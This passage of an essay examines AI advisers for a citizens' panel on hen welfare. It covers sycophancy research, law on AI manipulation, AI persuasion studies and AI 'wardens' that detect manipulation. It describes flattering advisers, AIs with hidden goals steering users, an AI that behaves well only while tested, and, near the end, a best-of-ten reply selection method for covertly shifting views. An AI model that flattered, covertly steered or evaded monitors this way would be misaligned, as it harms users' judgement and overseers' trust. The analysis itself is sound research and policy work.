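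Open weights do make a thorough search easier. Outside experts can study the model's internal workings, and their findings stay valid because the file doesn't change. Releasing the data as well would help. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code. The animal charity and the producers' association could both search the data of a model like that for slant, if the model were good enough for the panel to use.

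### When the other side has a stronger adviser

Downloadable models are also somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap between a member's adviser and a laboratory's own could be longer.

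For most people the practical gap is much larger, because they can't run the best open models at home. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly ninety times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. A member would have to either use a much smaller model or rent a server and trust whoever ran it.

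A weaker adviser is good enough for looking up the price of eggs, but its weakness matters when it has to answer a stronger adviser. Suppose the producers' association uses the best closed model to write ten arguments, each with one misleading step. An equally able adviser that caught 90% of these steps would miss one, while the member's own adviser, if it caught 60%, would miss four. She might then trust those four arguments more because her own adviser had approved them. Nobody has measured how much a three-month lag matters for this purpose.

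Private ownership could also make the panel less equal. Members who could pay for stronger advisers would make better arguments, whether or not they were right. The ministry could offer everyone the same strong model and let them keep their own records, but they would then have to trust the ministry not to alter the model.

### Angels on the shoulder

Forethought has sketched several personal tools that it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder", meant to help people make decisions they will still endorse later. One, "deep briefing", would research a decision and summarise the main options, uncertainties and trade-offs, while two others deal with the user's own thinking.

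"Reflection scaffolding" is an AI coach. It would build a psychological map of the user from conversations, and perhaps from journals, voice notes or video, and store it locally and encrypted. The user would do most of the talking, while the coach would ask occasional questions, push back on things that seemed wrong, and help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want. On the panel, it might ask whether she gave a high number because she cares about hens or because everyone at her table does.

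A "guardian angel" would run constantly alongside a member's email, chats and documents. It would look for signs that she was about to do something she might regret, including signs of tiredness or hurry. Depending on how serious the problem seemed, it could do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. If she was about to vote for 80 late on Sunday after favouring 40 that morning, it could suggest that she sleep on it, which is advice that doesn't depend on any view about hens.

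False alarms are a serious obstacle. Suppose a member would regret 10 of every 1,000 messages she sends, and the tool catches 9 of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. She would get 99 false warnings and 9 useful ones, and would probably turn the tool off. Forethought expects that people will tolerate such tools only if they are highly reliable. It also worries that the people who would gain most from reflection may be the least willing to try it.

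The same designs could be used against their owner. Forethought warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. If a tool can detect when a member is too tired to decide, a lobby could use it to learn when she would be easiest to persuade. She has good reason to insist on holding the data for this kind of adviser herself, unless the law reliably obliges the company that holds it to act in her interest.

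### An adviser that agrees with its owner

An adviser that nobody else can control may still be too obedient to its user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that either tended to take their side or did not.

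The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair a conflict. Giving the AI a neutral tone didn't help, and neither did telling people that the answer came from an AI. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), states that the sycophantic AI endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

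*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political views with 3,285 people. Some participants discussed a divisive issue, such as gun control or abortion, with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, and others with one instructed to question it. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a control group that talked about owning cats and dogs.

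The agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones did the reverse. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. The third experiment separated facts from validation and found that one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A member who told her adviser to stop flattering her would therefore remove the validation but not the one-sided facts, which are more harmful.

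The best evidence against this worry comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision, including investments, charitable giving and support for public policies. Each person said which way they leaned on ten of these. Before each final choice, a computer assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push such people apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't drive them further apart than having no chatbot. On the animal panel, an effect of 0.22 standard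 deviations would narrow a 20-point gap between two camps to about 16.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI with no AI. An ordinary chatbot may therefore be better than no AI but worse than a less sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

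People also don't seem to want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people like roughly the amount of agreement they already get, and dislike both heavier flattery and constant opposition. If so, most owners would choose neither a complete yes-man nor a tough critic.

Convergence is not always good for a panel. The ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer, so some of the movement there was towards the truth. But if two camps disagree about how much animal suffering matters, an adviser could bring them together by informing both or by pulling both towards its own slant. People also became more confident in their decisions, including those with no correct answer.

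### Months with the same adviser

Most of these experiments involved brief conversations, but someone might use a personal adviser for years. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models and found that personal information about users made the models' responses more emotionally attuned to them. Whether it made the models more or less likely to disagree with users depended on the role the models were playing. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week trial, and finds that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. A panel member who got used to such an adviser might find the other members tiresome and listen to them less.

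Repeated agreement can also make a person far too certain. Suppose a member thinks there is a 50% chance that her view is right, and believes that her adviser is twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong. Each agreement should then double her odds, so five agreements on what she takes to be separate grounds raise them from 1 to 1 to 32 to 1, or about 97%. But if the adviser would have agreed whatever she said, her confidence should still be 50%.

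Conlon and Schwardmann's model suggests that people who know how sycophantic their adviser is can allow for it, and in their experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged more. But United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a different model in which even an ideally rational person can spiral into false confidence. In an experiment for *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths gave people a classic puzzle about discovering a hidden rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the result as a sign that AI may strengthen confirmation bias.

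### Leuenberger's objection to personal advisers

The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger objects to personalised moral advisers in general, not only to flattering ones. *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger, 2025) starts from Queloz's view that practical deliberation is personal. If one person should believe that Paris is west of Prague, so should everyone else, but two people in the same situation may rightly make different choices because the answer depends partly on who they are. According to Queloz, Leuenberger concludes from this that generalist advisers are preferable to personalised ones, although the same view might seem to support an adviser that knows its user well.

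One reason to agree with Leuenberger is that a generalist adviser can explain what Kantians and utilitarians think about hens, but the member has to decide for herself which view is her own. A personalised adviser that predicts her answer from her past will tend to return her to her past views, even if it never flatters her. Leuenberger also warns, in *AI can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation*, that relying on algorithms can weaken people's ability to shape their own identities.

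Lang defends personalised advisers but sees a related difficulty, which he calls the Anchoring Problem. His adviser would build one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, then try to narrow the gap. Suppose its records show that a panel member wants to become a vegetarian, and on the second weekend she denies it. The adviser may have misunderstood her, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses because giving up meat is hard. The adviser will indulge every whim if it always accepts what she says now, but it will stop her from learning anything if it always holds her to what she said before.

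Lang proposes that the user and her adviser work it out in conversation, with the adviser asking for better reasons when a change is large, sudden and unexplained. Queloz replied in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that this would not be a conversation between equals. The adviser could cite 132 earlier occasions on which the user had felt differently, and she might give in even if the adviser was wrong. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2026), Lang answers that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that the user would be right to take notice if thirty close friends and relatives told her the same thing.

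But thirty friends remember different things and can contradict each other, whereas one program selects all 132 occasions. It might have left out 200 that pointed the other way. She could discover this only if she had the full record and could search it without the adviser's help. Lang also argues that outsiders would have little chance to interfere with an adviser that gets information only from its user. He accepts that it would be hard to verify that such an adviser isn't a "Trojan horse" for somebody else's values.

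### Agreeing beforehand to hear the other side

Members could protect themselves from an adviser that is too agreeable by telling it in advance to challenge them. On the first morning, a member might instruct her adviser to present the best case against her current figure before every vote, using text that the other side has approved. She would decide this while still unsure, and so more willing to hear objections. People tend to regard a chatbot that disagrees with them as biased. They may be more patient with one they asked to disagree, but nobody has tested this.

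Ownership makes such a promise easy to break, because a member who controls the instructions can delete the one that annoys her. To keep her promise, she could give up a little control by asking a friend or the ministry to hold the password, or by setting a one-day delay before any change takes effect.

There should also be limits on what the adviser's owner can promise. Lang argues that a person can't coherently use personalisation to submit to an AI that then disregards her perspective. She should be able to commit to hearing an argument, because she can still reject it, but not to accepting the adviser's conclusion.

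### Entrenchment by choice

Some people will decline any challenge and knowingly choose an adviser that agrees with them. Suppose a member starts at 30, would endorse 40 if fully informed, and is still at 30 after several weekends with an adviser that agrees with her. By Tarsney's test, the adviser hasn't misled her, because she is no further from her informed view than before. But she may now be so certain of 30 that she would never move to 40, and the test would not detect this.

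The ministry could measure this by giving everyone the same new, accurate figures about food bills after the last session and checking how far their views moved. If the average change was 6 points among people with generalist advisers and 2 points among similar people with agreeable personal advisers, the personal advisers had probably made their users less open to reasons.

Whether that is a failure of deliberation depends on when the person stopped listening. Someone who has thought about vegetarianism for years, heard the best arguments against it and made up her mind may reasonably want an adviser that helps her keep to her decision. She has finished deliberating and can start again if she wants to. Someone who avoids the opposing case from the beginning hasn't really deliberated, even though nobody has deceived her, because she can't know what she is giving up.

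She is entitled to do this in her private life. On the panel, though, her vote affects hens and other people's food bills, so the ministry can fairly require her to hear the opposing case first, whatever her own adviser tells her. The same condition would make sense in a long reflection. A community could use agreeable advisers to preserve its way of life, but its members should have to hear outside objections before they take part in an irreversible decision.

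## What legal protection exists against manipulation by AI advisers?

A panel member who runs her own adviser still depends on the company that trained it, and she has no way to punish that company if it misleads her, though a government can. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence passed in 2024, which bans some AI manipulation. But the ban would probably not cover an adviser that steered the animal panel with true statements.

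### The European ban

The ban is in Article 5 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, it applies only if four conditions hold at once:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
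4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition is fairly broad. Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, manipulative ones typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, because an AI can learn it from its training data, but the ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The Commission's examples of deception include an AI that recognises a test, behaves well during it and then returns to its old behaviour.

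The Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs under the third condition. As in consumer law, a regulator need only prove that the technique was likely to impair the judgement of an average member of the group, not that anyone's decision changed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* warns that influence on people's values and opinions is a highly subjective criterion and may be hard to apply.

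The fourth condition covers physical, psychological and financial harm. Regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm can be reversed.

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Releasing a model as open source doesn't exempt its developer. But each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies, so a ministry that slanted the AI adviser to its own panel might not be fined. The Commission also wants regulators to read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Its guidelines are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, so courts could read the Act differently.

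### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for enforcing the ban on systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the panel used OpenAI's chatbot, a complaint would go to the AI Office. If a contractor built the adviser on another company's model, the complaint would normally go to a national regulator.

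Some EU countries were slow to appoint a national supervisor. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Denmark still had no national supervisor in August (B.T., 2026, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*). The EU's own evaluation unit is small, with 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

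In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure the Act is fully enforced, so that such requests can be followed by evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. That month, national governments were still comparing their early experience of the prohibited practices.

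The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that most member states it consulted saw no need to change Article 5, which contains the ban on manipulation, mainly because nobody had experience of enforcing it. Of 547 responses to a public consultation, slightly more than 10% proposed new bans. One proposal was to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging, but the Commission thought this did not meet the threshold. Legislators have since banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, a harm much easier to recognise than a slanted account of a moral issue such as hen farming. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

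### Duties on the largest companies

Developers of the most advanced models have a separate duty to address the risk of harmful manipulation. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must also write scenarios of how each risk could arise. If they judge the risk unacceptable, they have to reduce it and assess the model again.

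The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This suits the panel better than Article 5 does, because nobody has to show that a particular user was harmed. But the developer is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and its assessment would reveal little about instructions a contractor added later.

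Breaking the rules for general-purpose models can cost a developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also evaluate a model and restrict access to it.

Another law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the systemic risks that their design creates, including negative effects on civic discourse. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot designated as one of these services, and OpenAI has until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI might therefore have to examine whether ChatGPT pushes public debate in one direction, even if each conversation has little effect.

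Since August, companies have also had to make their chatbots tell users that they are talking to an AI (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). This duty is probably the easiest to check, but AI labels made no significant difference to persuasion in the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

### The United States

The United States has no general ban on AI manipulation. The closest thing is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice or use of a product. A company could break this rule by selling the panel a "balanced" adviser that it had secretly told to favour one side. Deception would be harder to prove if the company had promised nothing about balance. To call a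 practice unfair, the agency must show substantial injury, which raises the same difficulty as the European harm test.

The agency has started to use its powers on AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law and had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A finding that either company had misdescribed its safeguards would not show that its chatbot had steered anyone's moral views.

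State laws mostly deal with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in some cases, to disclose that the companion is an AI. California's law also adds protections for children and lets injured users sue. An adviser that only answers questions about farming is probably not a companion under either law.

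Federal purchasing rules address the panel's problem more directly. An executive order of July 2025 tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't cover what companies offer the public, and a model with an unintended slant could still comply.

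The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. According to Reuters, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. If those standards don't cover influence on users' opinions, an AI adviser could pass its audit without anyone checking whether its advice is slanted.

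Any broader American law would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a law against true but one-sided moral arguments would be very hard to defend. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the court's majority also rejected the idea that a government may correct the mix of opinions that private companies present.

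It is unclear whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that Character.AI's answers were protected. Even if an AI has no right to speak, its developer may have one, and users may have a right to hear the answers. A government has more freedom to set rules for an adviser it buys for its own panel, because it can write its requirements into the contract.

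### China

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft would ban providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Providers would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours, and would have to have a person take over when a user threatens suicide.

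The clause on unreasonable decisions has no separate test of significant harm, so it could cover influence that Europe's ban does not. But someone has to judge which decisions are unreasonable. The draft also requires training data to reflect "core socialist values", so the rules that restrict manipulation by companies would also make those companies build the state's preferred values into their products.

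### An adviser that tells only the truth

Suppose European law applies to the animal panel, and members are told that the charity's adviser is impartial. The adviser gives accurate figures about hens but never mentions food bills. As a result, a member who would have settled on 40 with full information settles on 55.

| Condition | Does the adviser meet it? |
|---|---|
| Sale, supply or use of an AI system | Yes. |
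| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Perhaps. The Commission notes that accurate information can mislead, and lists drawing attention to some content to hide other content as a subliminal technique. |
| Distorted behaviour and an impaired decision | Perhaps. The member lacked an important fact, and comparison panels could show that people with it tend to choose lower figures. |
| Significant harm | Probably not. |

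A change of moral opinion isn't a physical, psychological or financial harm, so the ministry would have to point to the consequences of the panel's recommendation. Suppose the government adopts better housing for all 20 million hens. At 300 eggs per hen and an extra 4 pence per egg, this costs consumers £240 million a year. But the Commission holds that the effect on each individual must be material too, and a family of five pays only £40. A farmer who goes bankrupt would have a stronger case, but the government's own decision comes between the adviser's omission and his loss, which makes it harder to prove that the omission caused the loss.

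Now suppose the producers' adviser hides the injuries that hens suffer in cages and brings the panel down to 10. The Act counts only harm to people, so the hens' injuries don't count. A regulator could conceivably act on behalf of bankrupt farmers against an adviser that steered the panel towards helping hens, but would struggle to act against one that steered it the other way. The harm test assumes an answer to the question the panel is supposed to consider.

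The Commission's guidelines also allow some covert steering towards good ends. In one example, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the ban does not apply because any discomfort is temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. Most people would agree that quitting smoking is good, but they would disagree about whether moving a panel from 40 to 55 is good.

European consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, but its rules on misleading practices protect only the decisions people make as consumers, which do not include how to vote on animal policy.

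### A duty of loyalty

One proposal would replace the harm test with a duty like a lawyer's to a client. A lawyer who secretly works for the other side has broken that duty even if the client loses nothing. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies that collect people's personal data should owe those people similar duties. He thought such duties could survive a free-speech challenge because professionals already accept limits on how they use what clients tell them.

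Applied to AI advisers, the duty would forbid a company from favouring its own interests, or a sponsor's, over those of the person asking for advice. An adviser secretly funded by the producers' association would break the duty by hiding the injuries to hens, even if everything it said was true. An openly partisan adviser would not break it, because members would know that it worked for someone else, just as people know that the opposing lawyer is not theirs.

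Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a business makes its money by influencing users, its directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. The free-speech argument is also weaker than it was in 2016, because the Supreme Court has since declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection.

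A duty of loyalty is also harder to apply to moral questions. A doctor can usually assume that a patient wants to be healthy, but a panel member has not yet worked out what she wants for hens, so a company could say that an adviser which always agreed with her was being loyal. The duty is more workable as a rule against secretly serving anyone else than as an instruction to serve her true interests. That rule would not cover an accidental slant, because an adviser that takes ordinary uses of animals for granted may not be secretly serving anyone.

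### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought. It allows governments to restrict how people express their beliefs in some circumstances, but never to interfere with the beliefs themselves. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the United Nations expert on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right should include protection against impermissible alteration of one's thoughts.

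This would cover what Article 5 misses, since a person could complain that someone had tampered with her moral judgement without having to prove that she had lost money or fallen ill. It would fit the panel particularly well because human rights treaties bind governments directly, and the ministry is part of the government.

But teachers, preachers and friends alter people's thoughts all the time. Because the right allows no exceptions, courts would have to define "impermissible" very narrowly to avoid outlawing ordinary argument. They could confine it to methods that bypass reasoning, such as subliminal images. An adviser that left out food bills would then probably not violate the right, because members could still reason about everything it told them.

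The right also limits how a government can protect people. If the ministry allowed only advisers whose moral views it approved of, members could complain that the ministry itself was interfering with their thinking.

### Should the law cover this?

The case for a wider law is that current laws may not cover manipulation of people's moral views. A company that tricks a few people out of their savings can face a huge fine, but it might face none for shifting a whole country's view of what it owes to animals. Most people would never notice such a shift, and no individual would have much reason to sue over it.

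If legislators removed the words "significant harm" from Article 5, a regulator would have to decide which omissions impaired a moral judgement. Leaving out food bills seems an easy case, but it is less clear whether an adviser must also mention the interests of insects, or the religious view that people may use animals as they wish. A government friendly to farmers could fine the charity's adviser for its omissions and overlook those of the producers' adviser. Officials are evidently willing to decide which moral influence is acceptable, since the American order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models and the Chinese draft lists values that models should include.

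Large fines would also encourage companies to have their advisers refuse moral questions. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a €700 million fine if a regulator thought its adviser's account of animal ethics was one-sided. Refusing would be cheaper, but it would leave people with less help and no better protection.

For these reasons, the law should probably leave one-sided moral argument unregulated in general and protect particular deliberations instead, as it already does with jury trials. In American federal courts, it is a crime to write to a juror to influence the verdict, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the verdict was wrong. A law on citizens' panels could similarly set rules that a court can apply without deciding how much hens matter morally. It could make it an offence to give the panel's adviser secret instructions, conceal who pays for it, or replace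 it between weekends without notice. It could also give the charity and the association equal access to the adviser and its records.

Legal protections would deter a lobby or contractor with money and a reputation to lose. They would help outsiders find an accidental slant but do little else about it, and they would do little about a foreign group that no court could reach. If an AI steered the panel for reasons of its own, a court could fine the company that made it, but the threat of a fine might not deter the AI.

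## Can any safeguard hold against an adviser far more persuasive than people?

People can no longer out-argue AI in text conversations, which makes an adviser that no court could deter more worrying. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with a persuader.

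The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the proposals, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI average.

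Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching improved their effect by only 1 point, which could be chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI. The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. But when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters.

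### Limits on volume and pace

The ministry could impose the same limits on the animal panel's adviser. They probably work by reducing the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade, and the share that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. A panel member would have a better chance of checking 12 claims than 37.

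But the slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, about as much as a coached champion. The limits also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100.

The experiment doesn't show that these limits would restrain a stronger system. The researchers had told the models to persuade people by providing information, and a word limit is bound to weaken that strategy. A stronger adviser might get the same effect from 12 claims by choosing the ones most likely to persuade each member.

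Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, defines superhuman persuasion as being clearly better than the best human persuaders in several important ways, which wouldn't require anything like hypnosis. The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* showed that today's systems can have very little influence outside the laboratory. But *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI will far exceed human persuasive ability within our lifetimes and may not be reliably truthful.

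### An AI that watches the adviser

If people can't out-argue the adviser, another AI might be able to warn them. AI systems would identify the techniques that manipulate people, and detectors would then flag those techniques during a conversation.

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people each make four decisions, such as which job candidate to hire, while consulting an AI. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", a less capable model that read the conversation and privately advised them when it detected possible manipulation. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. But when the AI was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often.

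Encouragingly, a weaker model might be able to protect people from a stronger one. In simulations where AIs stood in for the human participants, a weak warden cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and a warden as capable as the adversary cut it only slightly further, to 10.8%. But most of these decisions had a better answer, so an adviser revealed that it was steering when it pushed the worse one. The warden helped least with hiring, where it often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for steering. It may have the same problem with the animal panel's question, which consists largely of trade-offs.

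*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger effect. Its 488 participants asked an AI for advice while it secretly promoted a harmful belief. The AI moved people 15.3 points on a 100-point scale, but only 3.3 points when labels named its tactics and hidden motives. However, the labels came from a plan the AI had to write before each reply.

A real manipulator would not hand over its plan, so a detector would have to work from the conversation alone. One such detector scored between 0.01 and 0.11 for agreement with human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two annotators scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, so people also find it hard to agree on what counts as manipulation.

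In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) used a detector that worked from the conversation. Its live warnings reduced how often people followed manipulative recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Yet 80% of the 150 participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves. If warnings can change what people do without helping them see what is wrong, a dishonest detector could also steer them, for example by issuing a warning every time the panel's adviser mentioned food bills.

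### Christiano and Dai on equal defenders

The manipulators in these experiments were ordinary chatbots with hidden instructions. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai have debated what would happen if both attacker and defender were much more capable.

Christiano thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. Suppose an attacker writes many messages and sends a panel member the one it expects to mislead her most. To choose that message, the attacker has to predict how she will react. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction and warn her, without having to work out whether the sender is honest.

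He supports this with a simple case. Let *X* be the judgment she would reach after ideal deliberation, *X*′ the judgment she actually reaches, and *X*″ her own AI's best estimate of *X* after seeing *X*′. If her AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push *X*″ in a direction the attacker can predict. Suppose her AI knows that the attacker's messages raise any member's answer by 15 points, whatever the truth. If she reads them and answers 55, her AI will draw the same conclusion as if she had answered 40 without reading them.

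Christiano acknowledges that reality is more complicated. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation. People also don't want an AI to treat their judgments merely as evidence, and a panel would object if the AI "corrected" the panel's vote from 55 to 40. The attacker may also know things about other people that the defender doesn't.

Dai has in mind a different kind of attack, in which the attacker leads the member to a false philosophical conclusion through what looks like a normal conversation about ethics. Her AI may correctly predict that the conversation will move her from 40 to 55, but a good argument could move her just as far. If the attacker lied about hen housing, her AI could look up the facts. Dai thinks that neither she nor her AI could detect a philosophical error unless somebody had already worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true philosophical conclusions. He calls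 this subject metaphilosophy.

Carlsmith writes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that some of these questions may have no objectively correct answer. If they don't, the defender would instead have to know which conclusions she would endorse.

Dai also worries that such defences could harm honest people. If everyone's AI flagged messages that the sender would not naturally have written, someone who changed her mind in an unexpected direction would look like the victim of an attack, and other people's AIs might block her. Moral progress would then depend on whether the filters could predict it. For example, they would probably have flagged an ancient Athenian who turned against slavery.

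Christiano's argument is convincing for lies and threats, where the defender knows what counts as a mistake. Dai's is more convincing for moral arguments, because a defender can predict that an argument will persuade someone without knowing whether it should.

### Picking the best of ten replies

To put numbers on the attacker that chooses among many messages, first suppose that each of an honest adviser's replies shifts a member's answer up or down at random, typically by 0.1 point. Over 100 replies, most of these shifts cancel out, leaving a typical drift of 0.1 × √100, or 1 point.

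Suppose the adviser drafts ten replies each time and sends the one that will raise her answer most. On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Each reply therefore raises her answer by about 0.154 points, and 100 replies raise it by about 15, from 40 to 55. Each reply still looks ordinary, because an honest adviser would send one that raises her answer at least that much about one time in 16.

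The calculation assumes that the drafts' effects are independent, follow a bell curve, and add up without fading, and that the adviser can predict them perfectly. The last assumption is the least realistic. If the adviser's predictions correlated at only 0.3 with the true effects, it would move her by about 4.6 points, still well above the honest adviser's drift.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

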